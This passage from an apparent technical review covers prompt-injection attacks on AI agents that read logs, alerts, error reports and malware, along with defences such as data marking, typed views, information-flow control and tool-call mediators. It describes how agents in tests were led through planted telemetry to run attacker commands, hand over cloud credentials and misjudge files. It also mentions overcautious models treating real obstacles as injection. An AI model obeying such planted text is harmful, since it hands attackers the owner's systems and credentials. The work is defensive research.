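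Tenet says the Cloudflare attack also succeeded nine times out of ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SC Media reports that Claude Code was running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never ran a planted command in LogJack. Differences between the tests could explain the contrast. Shah used the same fixed set of texts for every model and counted only exact copies of the planted command as successes, while Tenet counted a takeover of the domain. The two tests also ran the model inside different software.

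Tenet may also have used more effective wording. In a separate laboratory test, its researchers had one AI session write an attack against another and use each refusal to learn which wording the second would accept. SecurityWeek does not say whether this produced the text for the Cloudflare attack. Either way, LogJack's 0% result does not show that Sonnet can resist an attacker who keeps revising the text. Tenet's 90% is also a rough figure because the press reports do not give the number of runs.

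The other two demonstrations used reports sent to Datadog and Sentry instead of blocked requests. These services collect errors and other telemetry from software, and websites often expose the keys that let outsiders submit reports. In the Datadog test, Claude Code read a fake alert, ran the attacker's command and gave away cloud credentials.

The Sentry test used two agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a fake error report and adopted the attacker's proposed fix as its own conclusion. A coding agent then accepted that conclusion and ran the attacker's code. A warning to distrust raw error reports might not have helped the coding agent, because it received an analysis from a trusted agent rather than a raw report. Seer's summary no longer showed where the attacker's claim came from, which can also happen when agents save notes.

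Estimates of how many organisations are exposed vary widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* says that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That estimate appears to come from the shares it gives for companies using Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). A company that uses Cloudflare is vulnerable only if it also has an agent that reads the logs and can change the settings. A more useful figure comes from Tenet, which found 48 organisations, including six in the Fortune 500, with a Cloudflare set-up that might be susceptible.

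Tenet reported its findings to all three companies in June 2026 and says they acknowledge that they cannot fully fix the problem on their side. This is plausible, since investigators need the text of blocked requests.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Shah, Pasquini and colleagues, and Nakajima all worked in test environments. PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* says that every reported GhostJacking attack also took place in a controlled laboratory test, with no confirmed use by criminals and no verified damage to customers.

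An earlier Tenet project came closer to a real attack. In June 2026, Tenet used fake Sentry error reports to get coding agents to download and run a harmless test program, a technique it calls Agentjacking. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that agents at more than 100 organisations ran the program, including one at a technology company worth about $250 billion. TechSpective (2026) calls this a controlled test. Tenet controlled the program, but the agents belonged to real organisations, so the result shows that the technique can work outside a laboratory.

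One hundred organisations would be about 4% of the 2,388 that Tenet identified with exposed Sentry identifiers, but this is not a success rate, because the published accounts do not give the number that received a fake report or had an agent that read it. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that agents ran the code even when told to ignore it. This result is less encouraging than the one for LogJack's passive prompt, although the two instructions may have been quite different.

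An agent sees only the stored report. Tenet, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, says the agent cannot verify whether an error came from a real crash or an attacker. An agent with access to the program could sometimes try to reproduce the crash, but that takes time and would not show that the suggested fix was safe. Sentry responded by filtering the specific text in Tenet's demonstration, which would not stop an attacker who used different words.

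Shah cites one related real attack, involving Amazon's Q Developer coding assistant, in which an attacker put a destructive prompt into an extension for a popular code editor. The prompt told the assistant to delete stored data, shut down servers and remove user accounts. It arrived through the software itself rather than through a log or alert, so the incident shows that attackers are interested in agents with access to cloud systems, but not that they have used telemetry to reach them.

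None of these accounts describes a criminal attack in which text injected into a log or alert led an agent to take a harmful action. This is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because one would be hard to detect. Hackread reports Tenet's warning that conventional security products may miss it, since the action would come from an authorised agent using an authorised tool. An organisation that later found a changed setting could trace it to its own agent and blame an ordinary mistake. To discover the attack, someone would have to find the log or alert that the agent read before making the change.

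## Showing sample text to the model only as data

Injected text works when a model mistakes it for something else, such as an analyst's instruction or a colleague's finding. One defence that takes little effort is to tell the model where the text came from, which Santos-Grueiro calls *data-only rendering*. The software that runs the agent marks everything from the sample as data and keeps it separate from the analyst's instructions. The text stays complete, so the model can still analyse it and the analyst loses no evidence.

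### How the marking works

Before the model reads a tool's output, ordinary software marks any text in it that the sample's author could have written. The mark depends only on where the text came from, so nobody has to guess which sentences are attacks. For example, a harmless function name gets the same mark as an order to stop the analysis.

The software marks the sample text with a boundary at each end and a label that gives its source. An attacker can write fake boundaries into a sample, so the software should make the real ones unpredictable, for example by including a new random number each time.

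The analyst's request and the agent's standing rules go in parts of the context that never contain text from the sample. Products can break this separation by accident. In Matan's attack on Gemini Cloud Assist, the product pasted a log entry into a prompt it wrote on the user's behalf.

The standing rules then allow the model to quote marked text, analyse it and use it to choose the next permitted check. They tell the model not to obey instructions in the text or assume that the text expresses what the analyst wants.

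The software has to do this again for every tool call, and the labels have to stay attached when the agent summarises its findings. Santos-Grueiro warns that once a system flattens its records into plain text, later checks cannot reliably determine where each part came from.

The labels also depend on whether the software can separate a tool's own text from the text it extracts from a sample. In G DATA's tests, two models counted a web address against an Office document, although the address was part of the extraction tool's information about itself. Labeling the address as the tool's own text could have prevented this. When the software can't separate the two kinds of text, the safe choice is to mark the whole output as coming from the sample.

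### The traced network event, before and after

Consider again the sample that sends a server a message claiming to be a harmless configuration tool that needs no network checks. The model might see the tracer's record of this in either of these forms:

| Part of the context | Everything mixed together | Sample text shown as data |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's request | In the same block of text as the tool output | In its own part of the context |
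| Network call | A line of the log | A record labelled as the tracer's |
| Attacker's message | Full text, with no sign of who wrote it | The same full text between boundaries, labelled as the sample's and as having no authority to give instructions |
| Rule about the message | None | Treat it as evidence and do not follow it |

The attacker's message is the same in both versions. With the second, a good agent would report the connection, quote the message as suspicious and continue its network checks. It might also look up the server, which is a reasonable use of information from the sample.

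All of this still depends on the model's judgement about whether to respect the labels, which check to run next and how much to believe of what it reads. The software gives the model better information about the text but doesn't limit what the model can do in response.

Marking text as data mainly defends against authority confusion. It doesn't show whether the text is true. The name of a password-stealing feature already looks like data, and a model that wrongly treats it as proof will probably do so with or without a label. A label may not help against text meant to provoke a refusal either, because the blocked models in Cohen's tests had already recognised the planted text.

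### Origins in 2024

In 2024, Microsoft researchers proposed *spotlighting*, a set of techniques that make outside text easy for a model to recognise. The simplest puts delimiters around the text. Another inserts a special character between words, and a third encodes the whole text so that it no longer looks like ordinary language. The last two suit malware analysis less well because they alter text whose exact form may be evidence. An analyst using them would need to keep an unaltered copy.

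In the same year, OpenAI researchers proposed the *instruction hierarchy*. They trained a model to rank the developer's instructions first, the user's next and text from tools last. When two sources conflict, the model should ignore the lower-ranked one. This training complements spotlighting, which helps the model see where text came from.

### What marking achieved in a controlled test

Santos-Grueiro's controlled RARE-Bench holdout provides the clearest measurement for reverse engineering. Showing the sample's text as data cut unsafe proposals from 35 of 40 to 15 of 40, a drop of 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 62.5). The programs, models and planted requests were the same in both conditions, so the change in presentation very likely caused the drop. This is a large gain for a measure that adds almost no overhead, but the attack still worked in more than a third of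 cases.

The broad RARE-Bench study found smaller benefits. One of the ways it presented samples to the model combined firmer instructions about authority, structured fields, the removal of wording that looked like a prompt, and an automatic check of the model's answer. These protections reduced the effect of the planted text by 8.56 points (95% interval 2.96 to 15.59) on the 374 cases that the scorer could resolve both with and without them.

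Santos-Grueiro cannot say which component helped, because all of them changed together. The automatic check contributed nothing to this result, because it left the planted mistake in place in all 28 answers where the models made it.

A simpler presentation that relied on the prompt alone did about as well as the combined one on a stricter measure, the share of adversarial cases in which the model finished the task, gave a usable answer and avoided the planted mistake. The prompt-only presentation scored 72.3%, the combined one 71.7% and the unprotected one 70.4%. These scores are close enough that a team could reasonably start with the prompt-only version.

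Results vary just as much in studies of logs. A similar warning eliminated nearly all successful attacks in Kim and colleagues' test but only about a third of them in Pandey and Bhujang's.

Marking sample text as data makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it, but can't guarantee that it won't, because the labels and the attacker's words still affect the same prediction. The probe experiments in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* suggest that a text's style can outweigh its label.

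### What training against injection achieves now

A label works better if the model has learned to follow it, so AI companies now train their models to resist injected text. OpenAI built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, found that older OpenAI models were highly vulnerable to its attacks, and used those attacks to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes more training of the same kind for Astra, released in September.

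Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in GPT-Red, OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 99.99% on the instruction hierarchy test, in which a user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. OpenAI has dropped two older injection tests because recent models score too high on them for the results to be informative.

GPT-Red's attacks also helped to train Astra, so its test may make the model look better than it is. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses, provides a better check. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), including co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes, describe a large public competition in indirect prompt injection (IPI) that Gray Swan ran. Gray Swan's IPI benchmark reuses attacks from its public arenas.

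OpenAI's version has 1,810 of these attacks, covering coding, computer use and other tool use. The main figure is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. Anthropic reports the same measure for its models in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* gives the results:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts, Gray Swan IPI |
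|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

The progress within each company is clear. Comparing the companies is riskier, because they may have selected different attacks or used different safeguards. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on.

In Anthropic's tests, attacks on Opus 5 also failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario were one independent trial, a true success rate of around 2% could still produce this result.

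There is less evidence about Gemini. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, Gemini's strong resistance on other benchmarks didn't extend to these tasks. The claim doesn't show how Gemini would compare with Claude or GPT on Gray Swan's attacks.

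Slightly newer models exist. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos 5.1 in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November.

### Why a good score may not protect an analysis agent

Astra's 99.79% is an average over single attacks, while its 8.5% gives the attacker 15 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time, so the extra attempts would explain part of the 8.5%. The rest presumably comes from the different attacks and settings.

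Malware authors can make far more than 15 attempts. They can test their text on a publicly available model before releasing the malware, then put the version that works into every copy. In an older result reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%.

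In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. A score from one kind of work may not apply to another, and none of the published figures above comes from a test on malware samples or security logs.

Gray Swan's benchmark tests whether agents take harmful actions, such as stealing data, destroying it or making unauthorised payments. Calling malware clean because of a planted comment is not one of these actions, so an agent could score perfectly on such a benchmark and still be easy to mislead about a file.

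Cheaper models need separate checks, because teams that process large numbers of files often can't afford the best one. An October news report, 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, gives indirect injection scores of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, so 4.20% of attacks on Luna succeeded. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2.94% of attacks on the previous Luna succeeded. If OpenAI kept the test the same, the newer model is slightly worse. TechRepublic notes that such percentages describe attacks in a test environment, not the odds of a real breach.

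Training can also make a model too suspicious. 鲍 reports that OpenAI saw its models sometimes mistake obstacles in a test for prompt injection. An analysis agent trained to ignore fake error messages like Gaslight's might likewise dismiss a genuine one from its own software.

Even so, teams should prefer a model that scores well on resistance to prompt injection. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra is large, and some of it probably carries over to malware and logs. How much is unknown, so a team should test its agent on the kind of material it will analyze before relying on the agent.

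### Filters for decompiled code

Crawford and McClure (2026), in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks Against Software Reverse Engineering*, tested two kinds of injection filter on the output of Ghidra. Their agent used Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They made 20 C programs containing injected text meant to make the agent describe a different program. Without a filter, all 20 attacks worked.

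The first filter searched for a fixed pattern found in imitations of the markers that divide a model's conversation. The second was a classifier, a small neural network that estimated how likely a text was to contain an injection. It used a frozen language model to turn the text into numbers and a trained layer to calculate that likelihood from them.

The classifier found all 20 attacks in the programs' string listings but flagged only 15 of the 24 decompiled functions that contained injected text. (Four of the programs had two such functions.) Crawford and McClure do not explain the difference. The classifier may average over the whole text, so that the ordinary code around an injection weakens the signal. The filters Shah tested had a similar problem with text inside log entries.

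Checking only the string listing would be a mistake despite the perfect score, because the agent also reads the program's decompiled code, where some text appears that is not in the listing.

On a separate test set, the two filters made opposite errors:

| Filter | Share of injections found | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 60% | 100% |
| Classifier | 100% | 83% |

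These figures match a test set of about 41 texts, five of them malicious. If the set was that small, the pattern filter missed two injections and the classifier raised one false alarm, so the percentages are very rough.

Attacks adapted to the classifier evaded it and still deceived the agent in 13 of 20 cases. The test assumed the attacker could measure the classifier's response, which would be harder with a private filter.

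### How much to rely on a filter

The best argument for a filter is that it needs very little compute. A pattern search takes a fraction of a second and gives the same result every time it runs on the same text, and even the classifier needs far less compute than a full analysis by a large model.

A filter that isn't very accurate can also be useful, because a hit is itself a sign of malice, as it was with the fake ESLint add-on. An analyst who sees a hit knows to look more closely, whatever the model concludes.

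Filters may also push attackers towards less effective attacks. When Crawford and McClure changed the formatting of their 20 attacks, the pattern filter missed every one, but their success rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 100% to 40%. On a larger model, OSS-120B, it fell only from 65% to 50%, so this benefit may shrink as models get better at understanding unusual formats.

False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than the small test suggests. If the classifier did raise one false alarm among 36 harmless texts, the same rate would be unworkable on real software, because a large program can have thousands of functions and the classifier would flag dozens of them even if the program were harmless.

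How a system responds to a pattern filter match matters as much as the filter's accuracy. Crawford and McClure suggest that a system could halt as soon as the filter finds a match, before it sends anything to the model. This protects the model, but it also lets an attacker stop the AI analysis, as some malware authors already want to do, by including text certain to trigger the filter. It is safer to handle a match like a refusal, by keeping the text, raising the file's priority and continuing the analysis by other means.

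The software should mark the sample's text as data even when the filter finds nothing. Treating unflagged text as safe would remove the protection against attacks that the filter missed.

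## Replacing free text with typed views

Marking a sample's text as data still lets the model read the attacker's words. A stricter defence withholds those words and gives the model a *typed view*, which represents the sample's content in fixed fields that each allow only one kind of value. A field might hold a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list the designer wrote in advance.

Values chosen from a short, fixed list are much harder to abuse than free text. A yes-or-no field carries one bit, and a choice from 16 options carries four. An attacker who controls the field can make its value wrong, but can't use it to tell the model to stop the analysis.

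The limit has to cover the whole record as well as each field, because a long list of numbers can spell out a message, one number per letter. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) therefore restricts the length of lists as well as the types of value. A single huge number could hide text in the same way, so a careful designer would also limit each number's range.

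### The traced network event as a typed record

Consider again the sample that sends a server a message claiming to be a harmless configuration tool. A typed view of the tracer's record might look like this:

| Field | Permitted value | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Handle | Identifier issued by the software | How to refer to this event |
| Recorded by | Choice from a list of tools | The tracer logged it |
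| Action | Choice from a list of system calls | The program tried to send data over the network |
| Time | Number | When this happened |
| Destination | Numerical address and port | Where the data was going |
| Result | Number of bytes sent, or an error code | Whether the call succeeded |
| Content | Text, binary or unknown | The data was readable text |
| Message | Withheld | Nothing |

The model can still report the connection, look up the address and search for other events involving it. But it can't detect that the program's own message described the program as harmless, which was the most suspicious thing about the event. It also can't determine whether the data included stolen passwords. The software should keep the full message for an analyst to read, but the analyst may not know it is worth opening.

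Extra yes-or-no fields, such as "contains a password" or "addresses an AI analyst", could recover some of the lost information, but something has to read the message to fill them in. A pattern search would miss a lot, and the message could mislead a second model into giving a false answer of the right type. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not prevent this kind of deception.

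Domain names, file names and function names are also a problem because, unlike numerical addresses, they can contain words that the attacker chose. The typed view can replace each name with a handle that a lookup tool accepts in its place, so the model could request a lookup of a domain without reading its name.

### Handles and the store of origins

Handles are central to RARE-Guard, the set of defences that Santos-Grueiro built and tested with RARE-Bench. The software gives each record a stable handle and keeps its *provenance*, meaning its recorded origin and the steps that produced it, in a lookup table outside the model. For each handle, this table lists:

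- the tool that created the record and the party that controls its payload
- the place in the program, or the event during a run, that it came from
- the kind of support it offers, such as text, program structure or observed behaviour
- whether working code can reach it
- any taint it carries.

The model receives a compact version of the record. When it makes a claim or asks for a tool, it cites the handles it relied on. The software then looks up each handle, and the lookup fails if the handle does not exist.

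So the model cannot establish where a piece of evidence came from just by saying so. If a sample contains a line made to look like the tracer's finding that the program is safe, and the model repeats it as the tracer's conclusion, the table still lists the sample as the source. The model could, however, cite a genuine record unrelated to its claim, so the software also needs rules about what each kind of record can support.

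The table identifies each record by its origin as well as its content. If the same string appears at two places in a program, it has two origins. Later checks can use these origins to avoid counting one piece of evidence several times.

### Labelling text or removing it

A typed record keeps injected text away from the model if it has no field that could hold a message. Designers also use "typed" for records that put the whole message in a field called "message" and label it as coming from the sample, but the model still receives any injected text in those records.

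RARE-Guard's records are mostly of the first kind. In Santos-Grueiro's workflow study, structured records still carried the planted text to the model. The structure helps because software can use the labels to enforce rules on what the model does next, but it protects the model itself little more than marking the text as data would.

Santos-Grueiro's experiments don't show how much removing the text would help, because none of them tested removal on its own. The best evidence on removal comes from agents that do office work and fix software.

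### One model reads and another acts

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an agent into two models. The *privileged* model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined* model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it, and the controller stores the email under a variable name. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize that variable's contents. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary under a second name, and shows it to the user when the privileged model sends a display command. The privileged model receives the two names but not the email or the summary.

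Willison allowed one exception, which is a typed view with a single field. If the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison also called the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that leaks text to the privileged model would undo the protection. In malware analysis, text in the sample can still make the quarantined model write a false summary for the analyst.

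### CaMeL checks where the data goes

Data extracted from an email can be unsafe to use even if the privileged model never sees the email's text. If an assistant needs Bob's address and uses the quarantined model to find it in an email, an attacker may be able to substitute a different address. The privileged model would then send the document meant for Bob to the attacker.

As Willison explains, Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) turns the user's request into a short program in a language similar to Python, then checks the inputs and outputs of each step so that data goes only where it should. The interpreter that runs the program tracks which sources each value came from.

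*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching these checks on halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection. The paper also describes two ways secret data can leak past CaMeL's tracking, one inside the tracked program and one through the ordinary code around it.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative in which every value carries a label and the rules for combining labels have machine-checked proofs. On the same banking tasks, their agent did about as well with enforcement on as CaMeL did with its checks off, and it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. The proofs cover how information flows through the agent, but not whether a quarantined model has understood a piece of malware correctly.

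### How FIDES tracks taint

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is labeled untrusted, so a model's answer is untrusted if there was any untrusted data in its context when it wrote the answer.

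Under a fixed policy based on these labels, a tool that could do damage, such as one that sends money, runs only if the model chose it in a trusted context. An agent that read its email directly would lose access to such tools at once, so FIDES stores untrusted results in variables and shows the main model only the variables' names, while leaving trusted results visible.

When the main model needs information from a variable, it can *inspect* the variable, which puts the text in its context and taints everything that follows, or it can query an isolated model and specify the type of answer. FIDES ranks these types by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a list, to free text. A designer can then allow a risky action to depend on an untrusted yes or no but not on untrusted free text.

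For example, a user might ask the agent to read three emails and set up a meeting if one of them requests one. The isolated model returns yes or no, and the main model receives only that answer. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into a variable, and the main model passes the variable to the calendar tool. An attacker could get a bogus meeting scheduled but couldn't make the agent send money.

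Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in four simulated settings. They used GPT-4o, now an old model. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, policy enforced | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
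| FIDES, policy enforced | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | 5.0% | 10.0% | 43.8% | 42.9% |

The policy reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero against the basic agent and from 21 to zero against FIDES. The policy therefore provided the security, while hiding text in variables restored some of the usefulness lost under it. FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent under the same policy, and 16 points more with o1, a stronger model at the time. FIDES was still far less useful than an unprotected agent.

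Costa and colleagues left typed answers out of the version they tested because few AgentDojo tasks needed them, so the results provide little evidence about typed views. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful, including ones that changed the agent's text without changing its actions. That exclusion is reasonable for a banking assistant, but a malware analysis agent's main product is a verdict, so changing its text may be all the attacker wants.

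In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the model the transactions' amounts and dates but hid their descriptions. The model judged a large payment suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password, which completed the task. An analysis agent could likewise flag a network connection from its address and size, but it would be guessing about the rest.

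### Restricting the types that pass between models

Jacob and colleagues tested typed answers directly. Their quarantined model could send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list. They built three agents this way:

- A shopping agent reduced each product review to two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supported the product and one for its relevance. The agent used the median scores, so a single hostile review had little effect.
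- A calendar agent reduced an email conversation to a list of possible meeting times.
- A bug-fixing agent reduced a bug report to a category, an estimate of the work involved, and the file and line numbers where the problem might be.

| Agent | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, typed | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
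| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The shopping and calendar agents lost no performance, because a few numbers or times contained nearly everything they needed. The bug-fixing agent completed about a third fewer tasks. Jacob and colleagues attribute this drop to the explanations in real bug reports, which often contain details that no list of categories covers. They also needed considerable testing to find a good set of fields.

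Bug fixing is the closest of the three to reverse engineering, but it is an easier case. The bug report was untrusted but the code was trusted, so the privileged model could follow a line number and read the code itself. In malware analysis, the code is untrusted, so a pointer to a suspicious function would lead the privileged model to text the attacker wrote.

### Newer work on recovering lost usefulness

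Later designs try to keep agents more useful under these restrictions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the usual comparison between protected and unprotected agents is unfair. An unprotected agent is scored as if every action can go ahead, while a protected agent fails a task if the policy blocks a step. In practice, many products would ask a person to approve risky actions from either kind of agent, but a protected agent has to ask only when it can't show that the action follows the policy.

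Prudentia builds on FIDES and gives the model information about the labels and the policy so that it can plan around them. Before the model opens a hidden variable, it has to explain why it needs to and what it will do next. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without human help and reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

Prudentia can also ask a person to *endorse* a piece of data, which relabels it as trusted. If an email contains ten harmless tasks, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. This would be a bad idea for malware, because an analyst who endorsed a decompiled function to save time would give the attacker's text as much trust as the analyst's own instructions.

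*APPA* (2026), whose corresponding author works for the vendor Archestra, instead has the agent inspect untrusted data in a confined side path, so that the data doesn't taint the main context. The agent completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. The tests used a security benchmark and business workflows, with policies written for them, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the AgentDojo results.

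The problem also arises between agents. In Tenet's Sentry demonstration, a coding agent trusted another agent's summary of a fake error report. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a November survey, describes multi-CaMeL, a version of CaMeL for several agents. It sends trusted instructions through one channel and data from tools through another, so the receiving agent's planner never gets the data as part of its instructions. In principle, this would have kept the fake fix from reaching the coding agent as an instruction.

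### A sanitiser for logs

Logs suit typed views better than malware does, because the organisation's own software determines their format. Pasquini and colleagues relied on this in AIOpsShield, the sanitiser that stopped every attack in their tests on IT repair agents.

AIOpsShield first has to find out where text from outsiders can appear. Before the agent goes into service, an automated tool visits the application's pages and submits a unique marker through every input it can find. It then searches all the logs, metrics and traces for the marker. Outsiders can write to any field that contains it.

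A language model then writes a pattern to match each kind of affected log entry and extract its parts. The software replaces the marker with five different random strings and checks that the pattern still matches each time. Attackers can't interfere at this stage because the entries contain no text from real visitors. The three test applications needed 84, 12 and 132 patterns.

When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield replaces each value written by an outsider with a neutral label such as "User#12". The same value always gets the same label, so the agent can still see that one user caused a hundred errors. Engineers keep access to the original logs.

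The sanitiser, AIOpsShield, barely reduced the agent's success rate when there was no attack. Across 12 repair and diagnosis tasks, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. The test could have missed a modest loss because it was small and the agent failed every run of some tasks with or without the sanitiser.

The faults in those tasks were problems such as a wrong port number or a missing database user, and text written by visitors is little help in diagnosing either. Pasquini and colleagues rely on that text being dispensable, and they acknowledge that AIOpsShield would fail if the setup missed an input or a log entry had no regular structure. They reran their existing attacks against it but did not report any test in which an attacker looked for such gaps.

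A security team would lose more information when AIOpsShield replaces text with labels. Repeated failed logins would still stand out because the labels preserve the counts, but an SQL injection attempt would not, because the evidence is in the replaced text. The team could use ordinary software to check the original text for known attacks and add the result as a typed field, but this would help only with attacks the software recognises.

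### Fixed plans and exploratory analysis

Reverse engineering can rarely be planned in advance. In G DATA's test, for example, emulation became the next step only after a search for the web address failed.

This is a poor match for CaMeL. Its program can branch on conditions, but the model writes every branch before it sees any data. Kolluri and colleagues say that CaMeL's plan therefore cannot depend on what its tools return. Pasquini and colleagues also doubt that defences based on policies or expected behaviour will extend easily to open-ended work such as investigating an incident.

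FIDES suits analysis agents better than its AgentDojo scores suggest, because its policy restricts only tools that could do damage. After inspecting a decompiled function taints the agent's context, the agent can still decompile other functions or search for strings. It can't change a firewall or close an alert, but an agent that has just read malware shouldn't do those things on its own anyway. Running the sample or contacting its server would need separate rules about tool calls.

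However, FIDES does not check the agent's answer to the user against the policy, because it treats that answer as harmless. A tainted agent could therefore call the malware clean without violating the policy.

Typed answers would let the main model direct the analysis without reading the sample. A quarantined model could read one function at a time and return a category, such as "decrypts data", and the number of the function to examine next. The attacker would still have some influence over each answer. A choice from 16 options at each of 50 steps adds up to 200 bits. That might be enough to steer the analysis away from the malicious code, even though no single answer could contain an instruction.

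Reading every function separately would make this kind of steering harder. Willison describes a *map-reduce* pattern in which a different sub-agent reads each untrusted file and returns only a yes or no, for example on whether the file is an invoice. If sub-agents read a program's functions this way, text planted in one function could mislead only the sub-agents that read it, but an attacker would naturally plant it in the function that matters most. Ordinary software could catch some false answers, such as a "no" when the question is whether a function uses the network and the function calls the operating system's network routines.

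Garby and colleagues offer a more flexible version of the same idea. Their language lets an agent copy its conversation, read something in the copy, then discard the copy and keep only the result. The result keeps its taint when it returns to the original conversation. APPA's side path serves a similar purpose, and the survey treats finding another way to finish a blocked task as a separate research area.

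There are no published results for any of these systems on malware. The nearest comparison is the bug-fixing agent, which fixed a third fewer bugs when its main model could not read the bug report. Performance would probably drop more for a malware agent whose main model could not read the code.

It may be more practical to use typed views after the analysis. One agent could read the full text with only harmless tools, then pass a second agent a verdict from a fixed list and the handles of the supporting records. The second agent could act on these without seeing anything the attacker wrote. It would still need a way to check the verdict, because the list allows "harmless" even when that is wrong.

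## Letting fixed code decide which tool calls may run

Marking a sample's text as data makes a model less likely to act on it, and typed views keep some of that text away from the model. Designers also need a defence for cases where the model follows injected text anyway. The usual one is a *mediator*, fixed code outside the model that allows or denies each tool call by rule. The model can only request a call, and the mediator applies the same rules to the request whatever the attacker's text said.

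### How a request passes through the mediator

Santos-Grueiro calls the mediator in RARE-Guard *Tool Authorization*. The model submits structured requests and cannot write its own commands. Each request names a tool, gives the tool's arguments, states a purpose and cites the handles of the records it is based on. Code then checks the request against the list of approved tools, the permitted form of each argument, the permissions the analyst has granted and the resource limits.

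Take the traced network event again, in which the sample contacts a server and claims to need no network checks. A good agent would want to know more about that server, so it might ask to look up the address in a database of known malicious addresses. The request could pass through the checks like this:

| Check | Why the lookup passes | What would cause a denial |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list | The lookup tool is on the list | A request for a command shell |
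| Arguments | The request contains one valid numerical address | Free text or a file path in place of the address |
| Analyst's grant | The analyst has allowed lookups for this case | An analyst's decision to keep the case offline |
| Resource limits | This is the third of 20 permitted lookups | A used-up allowance |

If the request passes every check, the software runs the lookup and gives the model the result as a new record. Otherwise, it denies the request.

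The attacker chose the address, and so had some influence over which lookup ran. RARE-Guard allows this because an agent has to follow leads from the sample. But it denies any request in which the sample determines which program runs or where network traffic goes. In the lookup, the address is only a search term sent to a database that the organisation chose. If the agent asked to connect to the server at that address, the attacker would have chosen the destination, and the mediator would deny the request.

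The mediator checks each tool call against the analyst's grants, which are stored outside the model's context, where nothing in a sample can change them. It therefore does not need to detect whether injected text has misled the model. If a sample asks for a restricted action and the model passes the request on, the mediator blocks it unless the analyst has granted that action, in which case the request goes through.

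The mediator only checks tool calls that the model makes, so it can't help if an attacker's message leads the model to skip the lookup. A team that wants certain network lookups to run every time has to build them into the software that runs the agent.

RARE-Guard logs each proposed tool call, the decision whether to allow it, and its execution as separate events. If it logged only executed calls, a blocked attack would look the same as no attack, and the team would not learn that its model was susceptible to prompt injection.

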